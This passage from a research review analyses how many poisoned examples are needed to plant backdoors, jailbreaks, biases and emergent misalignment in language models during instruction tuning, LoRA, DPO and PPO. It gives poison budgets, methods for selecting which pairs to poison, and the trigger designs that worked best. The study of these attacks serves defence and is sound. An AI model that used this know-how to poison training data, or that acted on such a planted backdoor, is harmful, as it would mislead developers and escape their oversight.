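Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used even fewer poisoned examples in *PoisonForge*. They mixed ten of them with 1,000 clean examples drawn equally from 20 tasks. The poison made up 1% of the examples and, in a typical case, 1.8% of the tokens. They wanted the model to mention something of the attacker's choice, such as a certain year or country, whenever it wrote a poem or a story. The attack has no trigger phrase, because the request for a poem is enough to set it off.

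The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, and searched 500 outputs per task for the chosen word. On poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and 16 versions of the attack. The most successful combination of model and version reached 91.5%, and the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models when each was attacked with the version that worked best on it. An attacker who had to pick a version in advance could do much worse.

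The number and share of poisoned examples stayed the same throughout, so the differences between versions come from the content of the poison:

- When each poisoned example repeated a fixed word five times instead of using it once, average success on poems rose from 26.0% to 57.7%.
- When any member of a category would do, and each example contained five mentions, success was 77.9% for years but 12.7% for people's names.
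- With a single mention, success fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000 words.
- The task mattered as well. Average success was 38.8% for poems written from a title, 22.0% for stories expanded from a summary, and 12.3% for stories built around given facts.

The gap between years and names arose because the models learned a general rule for years. After seeing seven different years in the poisoned examples, they used 39 different years on average, most of them new. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

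Sun and colleagues tried 20 poisoned examples (2%) on only one model, with the fact-based stories. The success rate rose in seven of eight versions, for instance from 4.8% to 28.6% for a person's name repeated five times, and fell in the eighth from 19.6% to 9.0%. No version reached 30%, so a reliable attack on this task needs more than 20 poisoned examples, but how many more is unknown.

The clean data contained no examples of the poisoned tasks, which probably made the attack easier. Ordinary poems in a customer's data would counteract the poison, as clean examples seem to have done in *Phantom Transfer*.

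### Classifiers and code models

A model fine-tuned for one narrow job can be easy to poison. The classifier in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system, and the backdoor makes it label such attempts harmless. Its training set has 546 clean examples. A finer test, with three runs per setting, fills in the range between the ten poisoned examples that failed and the 25 that worked:

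- 15 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 31%.
- 19 gave 56%.
- 22 gave 69%, with large differences between runs.
- 23 gave 92%. This is about 4% of the training set.

These figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, five poisoned examples (0.9%) gave an ASR of 58%, which levelled off at its maximum by 15 examples. In a model from another family, two of three runs with 25 poisoned examples reached an ASR of roughly 90% or more, and the third reached only 30%. With a longer trigger made of common words, 25 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 79%. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies with the model and the trigger, even for one small data set and one goal.

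The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is harder to state for code models, because recent studies give only the poisoned share of the data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) covers 28 poisoned versions of each of three 7-billion-parameter models, all meant to write insecure code. The poisoned share varied at random from 1% to 5%, and the number of training passes from one to three. This variety is useful for testing a detector, but it can't show how little poison would have worked.

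*Train in Vain* (2026) proposes that code owners poison their own files so that anyone who trains on them without permission gains nothing. With 1% of the data poisoned, StarCoderBase, an open code model, was about as capable after fine-tuning as before. Because the goal is general damage, the share of poisoned data may matter more here than the number of poisoned examples, as in Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's pretraining theory.

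Teaching a model to write insecure code may also take more examples than teaching it to output a one-word label. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on real files with a given security flaw still wrote that flaw fairly rarely. It attributes this mainly to the models' safety training, but adds that files with the same flaw do very different jobs, so a model needs many of them to learn the pattern. If so, an attack should need fewer poisoned files when they all do the same job. This fits *PoisonForge*'s results for years and names, where the models learned more from examples with an obvious pattern.

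What counts as one example differs for some specialised models. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaced five of a robot-control model's 500 demonstrations, or 1%. Each demonstration is a whole sequence of movements, and the model learns from it in chunks of eight actions, so five demonstrations supply far more than five training examples.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

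Many customers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The evidence is contradictory on whether this reduces the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. With the same ten poisoned examples, Sun and colleagues found an average attack success rate across three models of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that the poison has more influence when training can change only a few parameters, and that full fine-tuning dilutes its effect.

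Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found the opposite. They planted backdoors in BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, while fine-tuning it to classify text. LoRA resisted the backdoors better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%. They argue that LoRA limits how much training can change the model, which makes the model less able to learn a trigger. Both groups therefore use the same property of LoRA to explain opposite results.

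The learning rate alone can't explain the disagreement. Sun and colleagues set it ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, but Liang and colleagues did the same in their main comparison. LoRA's rank, which sets how many independent directions the added parameters can use, could explain part of the gap. Sun and colleagues used rank 64, while Liang and colleagues used rank 8 by default and found that a higher rank made backdoors easier to plant. Similarly, in the classifier experiments, 25 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. But rank doesn't explain why full fine-tuning, which restricts the updates least, was so hard to poison in *PoisonForge*.

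Training length may explain the difference. The BERT runs lasted up to 10,000 steps of eight examples each, or 80,000 examples, whereas each *PoisonForge* model saw only about 6,000. A fully fine-tuned model with a low learning rate may not have trained long enough to learn from ten poisoned examples. Liang and colleagues report shares rather than counts, so their results can't show how many examples either method needs.

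### Narrow task sets and broad mixes

The table gives the main results as numbers of poisoned examples and as shares of the full training set. Some studies report only a number that worked, so not every count is a minimum.

| Study | Model | Training set | Poisoned examples | Passes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T5, 3 billion parameters | about 5,000 examples, ten data sets | 100 (2%) | 10 | 92.8% |
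| Souly and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion | 1,000 instructions and refusals | 100 (10%) | 1 | 96% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | 1,000 to 10,000 instructions and refusals | about 50 (5% to 0.5%) | 1 | 60% to 80% |
| Sun and colleagues | 12 models, 2 to 32 billion | 1,010 examples, mostly from 20 tasks | 10 (1%) | 6 | 38.8% on average, 91.5% at best |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 569 examples of one task | 23 (4%) | about 6 | 92% |

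Narrow sets did not consistently need fewer poisoned examples than broad ones. The classifier needed 23, but the software agent in *SilentCall*, also trained for a single task, needed about 1,000, a larger difference than any in the table. One likely reason is that the classifier only has to change one label, while the agent has to write a complete hidden command.

Repeated passes over the data account for some of the variation. Sun and colleagues used ten poisoned examples and Tan and colleagues used fifty, but multiplying by the number of passes gives 60 and 50. The same product is about 130 for the classifier, 100 for Souly and colleagues, and 1,000 for Wan and colleagues. Small datasets often get several passes, so an attacker can write fewer examples for the same exposure, though training on one example six times is not the same as training on six different ones.

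An attack on a narrow dataset probably needs fewer poisoned examples because it has fewer kinds of request to cover. When Wan and colleagues put all their poison into two of 756 tasks, it hardly affected the others, so an attack on a general assistant has to cover many kinds of request, while an attack on an insurance classifier has to cover only insurance claims. But this advantage comes from the attacker's narrower goal, and an attacker who wanted to affect only a general assistant's insurance answers might need no more examples than for the classifier.

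The studies in the table can't test this, because they differ in model, number of passes, measure of success and the attacker's goal, which may be a wrong label, a harmful answer or a country's name in a poem. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to plant the same backdoor in the same model and keep the amount of clean data equal, drawing that data from one task in some runs and from many in others.

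## Experiments on preference data

In instruction data, 50 to 100 poisoned examples were usually enough for a jailbreak backdoor. Preference data has proved harder to poison. With DPO, the same goal has taken from about 200 specially selected pairs to about 2,000 random ones. With a reward model and PPO, about 2,000 pairs worked in one study and failed in another. Some of these differences come from how each method uses a pair of answers, and some come from weak poison and unequal training settings.

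### How a flipped pair acts on the model

To poison a preference pair, an attacker usually adds the trigger to the prompt and swaps the labels on the two answers, so that the harmful one counts as better. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, A is the answer labelled better and B is the other one. π(A|x) is the probability the model gives to answer A, and π₀(A|x) is the probability under the frozen copy of the starting model. DPO trains the model to reduce this loss:

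loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. In a flipped pair, A is the harmful answer, so each update raises its probability relative to the safe one. Updates are larger for pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels. As clean pairs teach the model to prefer safe answers, the flipped pairs become the ones it ranks contrary to their labels, and their updates grow until it learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present.

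In the older method, the reward model r learns from the same pairs by reducing its own loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

PPO then trains the language model to maximise the following quantity, where y is an answer that the model has just written:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy.

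The attacker's answers are used only to train the reward model. PPO then rewards the language model only for answers it generates itself. If the language model refuses every harmful request, with or without the trigger, a corrupted reward model has no harmful answer to reward. The trigger must also appear in the PPO prompts, which happens only if the developer reuses prompts from the preference data. The KL term also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour, so a small extra reward for harmful answers may not outweigh the penalty.

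### One jailbreak backdoor at three stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted one jailbreak backdoor in instruction data, DPO pairs and reward-model pairs. They trained Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B with instruction tuning followed by DPO, PPO or both, then tested the models on 250 harmful questions with and without the trigger.

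They report poison as percentages, but the percentages refer to different data sets:

- The instruction set has 24,500 examples, made up of 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. The percentage covers only the refusals, so 2% means 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set.
- The preference data is the "harmless-base" part of HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic in which people chose the less harmful of two chatbot answers. Sanderson and colleagues do not give its size, but Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, count 42,537 pairs. The numbers in Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, agree. If the 2026 experiments used all of them, 1% is about 425 pairs.

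Immediately after instruction tuning, 90 poisoned refusals gave an attack success rate (ASR) of over 90%, and the models still refused nearly all requests without the trigger. This is close to the 100 examples that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Poisoning only the DPO data took more examples. In the smallest Qwen model, 638 flipped pairs (1.5% of the data) gave an ASR of 92.8%, and 851 (2%) gave 100%. Poisoning only the reward model's data failed, with an ASR near zero even when 5% of the pairs (about 2,130) were poisoned.

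DPO therefore needed about seven times as many poisoned examples as instruction tuning, but the two stages also differed in their learning rates and data sources. Both used batches of 16 and one pass over the data, but the learning rate was ten times lower in DPO, and a lower learning rate tends to raise the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The test questions came from the same collection as the refusals, while the DPO pairs came from a different one.

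The DPO poison was probably weaker too, because the researchers flipped randomly chosen pairs. One poisoned pair they print is about why people refuse a Covid-19 vaccine, and neither answer is harmful. Flipping pairs like this teaches the model nothing about harmful requests, but they still count toward the 638. An attacker who wrote clearly harmful answers for every pair might need fewer pairs.

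### A "fixed" budget that varies in size

Sanderson and colleagues also tested how an attacker should divide poison between instruction data and DPO data. They compared strategies under what they call a fixed total budget of 1.5%, the sum of the percentage of refusals poisoned and the percentage of DPO pairs poisoned. But the number of poisoned examples is not fixed, because 1% of the refusals is 45 examples and 1% of the pairs is 425. The 1.5% would be 68 examples if it all went into refusals and 638 if it all went into DPO pairs.

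The table converts their results for the smallest Qwen model into numbers:

| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned DPO pairs | Percentages added | Total examples | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (4%) | 0 | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 90 (2%) | 212 (0.5%) | 2.5% | 302 | 60.8% |
| 23 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 1.5% | 448 | 100% |
| 0 | 638 (1.5%) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 851 (2%) | 2% | 851 | 100% |

The combination that reached 60.8% success used about a third fewer poisoned examples than the one that reached 100%. The researchers describe it as a larger budget that did worse, but its lower success is less surprising given the smaller number of examples.

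The paper's main conclusion, that dividing the poison between the instruction data and the DPO data helps, still holds after the conversion. The divided attack used 448 examples and succeeded on all 250 test questions, while an attack with 638 examples in the DPO data alone failed on 18. The divided attack also reached a high ASR earlier in DPO training. Adding 23 examples to the instruction data seems to have reduced the number of DPO pairs the attacker needed by about 200 or more.

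### Clean preference training after poisoned instruction tuning

Clean DPO training suppressed the backdoor from the 180 poisoned refusals in the table, so they had no effect by the end. The same happened in the other models with 23 poisoned refusals, and clean PPO suppressed the backdoor from 90. The budget of 90 therefore applies to an attack tested immediately after instruction tuning. A backdoor that lasts through clean DPO needs more than 180 poisoned refusals in the smallest Qwen model, but how many more is unknown.

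This also limits how far the 100-example result in Llama applies to a developer's own instruction data. Souly and colleagues tested that model right after fine-tuning. That is a fair test for a customer who fine-tunes a finished model and then deploys it, but a developer would usually do preference training next.

Sanderson and colleagues argue, mainly from their PPO experiments, that clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor. In the larger models, 90 poisoned refusals followed by clean PPO gave an attack success rate near zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect by itself in these models, but combining it with the 90 poisoned refusals produced a strong backdoor. In Llama, 23 poisoned refusals were enough to make answers to triggered prompts clearly more harmful when 5% of the reward model's pairs were also poisoned. The smallest Qwen model resisted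 the combined attack even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

The way PPO works likely explains this. Poisoned refusals train the model to write harmful answers when the trigger appears, and the corrupted reward model can then reward those answers. But the reward model was already corrupted when PPO began, so it may have preserved the backdoor without needing to restore it.

The researchers tested revival more directly with a longer pipeline. They poisoned the instruction data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, but the backdoor did not come back. When they planted it during DPO instead, it lasted through the same PPO stage. Clean DPO therefore seems to have removed the earlier backdoor, or at least weakened it too much for this attack to revive.

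In another experiment, two attackers worked separately with different triggers, one poisoning the instruction-tuning data and the other the preference data. With 45 poisoned refusals and 425 flipped DPO pairs, the DPO trigger lowered the average safety score of Llama's answers from 1.14 to −5.23, while the instruction-tuning trigger lowered it only to 0.44. In the PPO version, which used 45 refusals and about 1,280 flipped pairs, neither trigger had much effect. The benefit of combining stages may therefore depend on using the same trigger in both, although the PPO runs also used less poison than the successful combined attack.

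Sanderson and colleagues point out that flipped pairs cannot enter through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that can work without preference labels. The last stage of Olmo 3 can also work without them. Flipped pairs can still enter if a model has an earlier DPO stage, as Olmo 3 does.

### From a corrupted reward model to a corrupted assistant

Rando and Tramèr measured the two steps of the older method separately. Their attacker is a paid annotator who writes harmful prompts containing the trigger and labels the more harmful answer as better, though similar poison could also come from chatbot users' ratings. They trained reward models and assistants from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 42,537 pairs.

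Without poison, the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher score in about 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning changed only the result with the trigger:

- 212 flipped pairs (0.5%) lowered it to 42.5%.
- About 2,130 pairs (5%) lowered it to 28.2%.
- About 4,250 pairs (10%) lowered it to 27.2%.

On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% throughout, so a developer who tested only on clean data would see nothing wrong.

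The backdoor appeared in the final assistant only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the pairs, ten times as many as it took to make the reward model wrong more often than right. This threshold was the same for both model sizes. The researchers measured success by having a clean reward model score the answers to 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. They don't report an attack success rate, so the 5% marks the point where answers became clearly more harmful, not the amount of poison needed to reach a given success rate.

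A reward model can also rank two answers wrongly with little confidence. Rando and Tramèr found that more poison made the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings. More poison also put more triggered prompts into PPO, giving the language model more chances to write a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. Both effects help explain why the attack needed so much more poison to work through PPO than to corrupt the reward model.

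Poisoning 3% of the pairs, or about 1,280, was enough in two variations of the attack. The first ran PPO for two passes over the prompts, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% poisoned and one pass. The second poisoned only prompts about murder, and the backdoor worked well on that topic but poorly on others. Wan and colleagues similarly found that a broad attack on instruction data needed poisoned examples in many different tasks.

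The success at 5% seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments, in which poisoning 5% of the reward model's data failed by itself. This may be because Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data for instruction tuning, so their main experiments attacked both stages. They say the attack works with clean instruction data too, but give no figures for that version. If it works equally well, differences in the PPO settings or the models must explain the conflict.

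When Rando and Tramèr tested instruction tuning alone, the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts even with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, whereas 90 poisoned refusals were enough in the 2026 study. The content of the poison may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr used answers that annotators had rejected, many of them only slightly worse than the preferred ones. The 2026 attack replaced refusals with answers that clearly complied.

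### The 0.5% figure for DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues report in their abstract that an attack on PPO needs to poison at least 4% of the data, while an attack on DPO needs only 0.5%. This eightfold difference depends on how the attacker chooses which pairs to poison. With random pairs, the attack on DPO needed about 4% to 5%, much the same as for PPO.

To reach 0.5%, the attacker first trains a model with DPO on the clean data. The attacker uses this model to find the pairs with the largest gap between the better and worse answers, measured by the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, then flips those pairs and adds the trigger. Because the clean data strongly teaches the opposite ranking, the flipped pairs produce especially large updates.

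The researchers rated harmfulness with GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Poisoned pairs | Selection | After 2 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 (0.5%) | random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 212 (0.5%) | largest gap | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1,701 (4%) | random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 1,701 (4%) | largest gap | 4.18 | 4.24 |

After five passes, 212 selected pairs had about the same effect as 1,701 random ones. After two passes, they had hardly more effect than 212 random pairs. The 0.5% budget therefore depends on a long training run as well as careful selection, and the developer decides how long to train. The budget needed also varies by model. In Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, selected pairs had only a modest effect at 0.5% and a strong one at 1%, as measured by a clean reward model's scores of the answers.

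Such an attacker needs the full preference data and enough computing power to train on it. Knowing the target model also helps, because the pairs with the largest gaps for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An annotator who sees only their own share of the prompts could not make this selection.

Choosing which pairs to flip did not help against PPO. Rando and Tramèr flipped the pairs that were most clear-cut according to a clean reward model, and the attack was about as effective as with random pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two separate learning steps protect it from this kind of targeting. Their evidence suggests that DPO is easier to poison than PPO if the attacker knows a good deal about the data and the model, but not if they flip pairs at random.

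In the 2026 experiments with random pairs, DPO needed 1.5% to 2% poison, while poisoning the reward model failed at 5%. This difference may not come from the method alone, because the DPO runs trained every parameter and the PPO runs used LoRA. The DPO figure is also less than half the 4% to 5% that Pathmanathan and colleagues found on the same preference data. Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA for DPO and a different measure of success, and either could account for some of that gap.

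An attack without a trigger needed far more poisoned pairs. Even with selected pairs, it had to poison about 25% of the data, or more than 10,000 pairs, to match the effect of flipping a random half of the data.

### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested a wider range of models and some milder goals. In one attack, the trigger makes a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration in its answer. They poisoned 3% of the full HH-RLHF collection, or 4,824 of its 160,800 pairs. In each poisoned pair, they edited the original preferred answer to include the chosen name or topic and labelled the edited version as better.

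Across 22 models, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, averaged over the four targets. Model size did not explain the range, because larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. The effect depended heavily on the choice of trigger. With the same number of poisoned pairs, a trigger that reads like an ordinary question raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points in Llama-3 8B, while a phrase that was out of place in the conversation raised them by 93.6 points.

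For three of the models, the researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Tesla in the same Llama model, they got

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the pairs, written as a fraction. The logarithm must be the natural one, since the formula then gives the clean model's actual rate at r = 0. The formula means that each additional 1% of poison, or 1,608 pairs, multiplies the rate by about 4.2:

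- With no poison, about 0.06% of answers mention Tesla.
- With 161 poisoned pairs (0.1%), about 0.07% do.
- With 1,608 (1%), about 0.25% do.
- With 4,824 (3%), about 4.5% do, slightly below the measured rate.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. But their fitted formula implies that small amounts have little effect, because exponential growth from such a low rate starts slowly. The formula also gives rates that are too high once mentions become common. For Trump in the same model, it gives a mention rate of nearly 190% at 3% poison, which is impossible, while the measured increase was 86 points.

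These experiments cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters, because the data set stayed the same size and so the two rose together. The same is true of the other preference studies here. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen, because 3% poison with two PPO passes worked less well than 5% with one. But the reward model in the 3% run had learned from only 1,280 flipped pairs, and extra PPO passes do not change the reward model. The smaller number of flipped pairs could explain the weaker result even if the share has no effect.

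If the number of flipped pairs matters, as it does for backdoors in pretraining and fine-tuning, the 638 pairs that gave 92.8% might also work in the larger Olmo 3 Instruct set, where they would make up 0.25% of the pairs. If the share matters, an attacker would need about 3,900 pairs in that set. To find out which matters, someone would have to plant the same number of flipped pairs in preference sets of different sizes.

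Fu and colleagues also provide a closer comparison between instruction tuning and DPO than the 2026 study does. They used the same poisoned prompts and preferred answers at both stages, in the same number and with the same learning rate. This was the average increase in mentions, in percentage points:

| Model | Poison in instruction tuning | Poison in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 95.3 | 42.5 |
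| Qwen-1.5, 14 billion | 96.7 | 81.9 |

The poison had more effect in instruction tuning in all three models, though the difference varied greatly in size. Batches were half as large in instruction tuning, so the models were updated twice as many times, which may have helped the attack. It is unclear whether clean DPO followed the poisoned instruction tuning. If it did not, the comparison leaves out the step that suppressed the jailbreak backdoor in the 2026 experiments.

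Switching from DPO to another preference method made a smaller difference. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods under a separate attack meant to make triggered answers less helpful or less harmless. The attack lowered the average score by 30 points with DPO, by 23 with identity preference optimization (IPO), the most resistant method, and by 27 to 29 with the other three.

### Preferring an answer without writing it

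A model can also learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly yet rarely act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who offer data that raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. Most of their experiments use poisoned supervised fine-tuning data, but one uses poisoned preference data for DPO. In that experiment, the trigger is any prompt about artificial intelligence, and the intended response expresses a negative view of it. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer expresses that view and the rejected answer gives similar information without it.

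The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They don't state how many pairs they used, but 10% of the full HH-RLHF collection would be about 16,000.

Supervised fine-tuning needed far fewer examples. With the same topic as the trigger, 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 made a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model label at least 99% of new AI texts as negative, although none were. Writing a single label is much easier than working an opinion into a full answer, so this comparison favours fine-tuning. A fairer comparison is with an attack that made models refuse harmless requests about two sensitive topics, where 266 poisoned examples out of 13,300 gave an ASR of 91.7% in Qwen and 99.7% in Gemma. The goals still differ, and Wu and colleagues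 ran each configuration only once.

Their fine-tuning results also show that copies and paraphrases of poisoned examples are less effective than new ones. In some versions of the AI-topic attack, the poison entered the training set through a benchmark's test data, which the developer repeated or paraphrased to get more examples. At 2% poison, the training set had 200 poisoned examples based on only 50 original texts, and the ASR stayed below 8%. The 100 examples that gave an ASR of at least 99% came from a larger and more varied pool.

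To see why DPO did so poorly, Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers in each poisoned training pair. Before DPO, Pythia gave the negative answer the higher probability in 6.5% of these pairs, and Qwen in 1.3%. Afterward, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%. Both models had learned the attacker's preference, at least on the training pairs. Some of this could be memorisation, because the researchers did not report the same test on new pairs.

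They suggest that the cause is the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer, whereas DPO can reduce its loss just as well by lowering the probability of the other answer.

A model can strongly prefer a negative answer to its neutral partner and still be very unlikely to write it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the natural logarithm of the negative answer's probability is −120 before training, and that of its neutral partner is −110. After DPO, they are −118 and −135. The negative answer is now about 24 million times as probable as its partner, but its own probability has risen only about sevenfold and is still tiny. When the model writes freely, it can produce any of a vast number of other neutral answers, and the poisoned pair did little to make those less likely.

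This may be why a jailbreak backdoor worked so much better in DPO than an attempt to instill a negative view of AI. Refusals tend to be similar, so lowering the probability of one probably lowers the probability of most others, and a model that stops refusing is likely to comply. Neutral answers about AI have much less in common. The same reasoning could apply to Phi-2 in *PoisonBench*, where 4,824 poisoned pairs barely increased mentions of the chosen names, because a model that avoids one answer that doesn't mention Tesla can easily write another that doesn't mention it either.

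## Experiments on behaviour changes without a trigger

An attacker may want a model to behave differently all the time, not only when a trigger appears. For example, the model might comply with every harmful request, favour one company over its rival or advise patients against a vaccine. The results of *Phantom Transfer* suggested that both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data may matter for such attacks.

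### How clean examples dilute the poison

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 similar questions about a vaccine, and 100 of the answers advise against it while 900 recommend it. A model lowers its training loss most by matching these proportions, so it would learn to advise against the vaccine about 10% of the time. With p poisoned answers and c clean answers to the same kind of question,

chance of the poisoned behaviour ≈ p / (p + c)

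Adding a trigger to the 100 poisoned questions makes c zero for questions with the trigger, because all of them have poisoned answers. The chance of a poisoned answer to such a question then approaches 100%, however many clean questions there are without the trigger.

Only clean answers to similar questions count toward c, so adding a hundred thousand poems or Python programs would not change the result. The success of an attack without a trigger should therefore depend on the poisoned share of the data about its subject, which can be far higher than the poisoned share of the whole data set. The formula is only a rough guide, because training usually stops before a model matches the proportions exactly, and the model also keeps some behaviour from earlier training stages.

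This may also be why Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip many more preference pairs without a trigger than with one. Nearly all the clean pairs in their data trained the model to prefer the less harmful answer, which is the opposite of what the flipped pairs trained it to do.

### Removing refusals with and without a trigger

The best-known attack without a trigger removes a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests and counted the answers that received the highest harmfulness score from GPT-4.

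Ten examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama. With 50 examples, Llama reached 80.3%, and 100 did not raise the rate further. Training went through the examples five times. For Llama, ten examples filled a single batch, so the attack with ten examples took five updates.

Ten is a very small budget, but these training sets contained no clean data. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues kept 100 harmful examples and added harmful requests with refusals. The rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell steeply:

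- With no refusals, it was 91.8%.
- With 10, it was 72.1%.
- With 50, it was 26.4%.
- With 100, it was 23.0%.

The attack's effect fell by three quarters even though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. With equal numbers of harmful answers and refusals, the formula above would give 50%. The measured rate was probably lower because the model already strongly tended to refuse.

The researchers then added a trigger to the 100 harmful requests and again mixed in 100 refusals. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% of those without it. This made the attack almost three times as effective as the earlier one, which used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but no trigger. This is the most direct comparison of an attack with and without a trigger, though it covers only one model and one mix of examples.

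Clean data on other subjects gave no such protection, and even helped to remove refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca instruction set without harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In Llama it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A study that mixes poisoned examples into ordinary instructions therefore needs a comparison run without them to separate the effect of the poison from that of the clean data.

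### Poison among unrelated text

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested three attacks, and in two of them the clean data had little to do with the poison. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and training made five passes over the set. The poisoned examples contained compliant answers to harmful requests in one attack and hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden in the other. The clean examples in both were passages from books.

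The third attack used a trigger. It taught models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year, and its clean data consisted of similar tasks with a different year in the prompt and safe code in the response.

Without a trigger, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned to comply with harmful requests to a moderate degree, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for political bias. Most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor. A trigger therefore does not always make an attack easier. Book passages contain almost nothing that contradicts an opinion about Biden, so c was close to zero even without a trigger. Writing vulnerable code, the backdoor's goal, is also harder than expressing an opinion.

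Bowen and colleagues also ran the attacks on 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more from the same poison. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.15 for harmful answers and 0.09 for political bias, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms in their regression. The trend for the backdoor was similar but statistically uncertain. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less vulnerable than smaller ones.

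Because every set was the same size, these results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. But they show that 100 or fewer poisoned examples can change a model's everyday behaviour when no clean data counteracts the change.

### Diluting emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It happens without a planned trigger. Several groups have tested how much good data it takes to prevent it.

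In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets that mixed good and bad answers from the same field. The size of the set was again fixed, at 6,000 examples. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code (4,500 examples) was insecure. Both counts are far higher than the 100 examples that were enough for a jailbreak backdoor in Llama.

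Smaller amounts of bad data still changed the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues tracked a pattern of activity that is strongest when the model processes speech by morally dubious characters. This activity rose substantially when 5% of the data, or 300 examples, was bad, although the model still showed no misalignment in behavioural tests.

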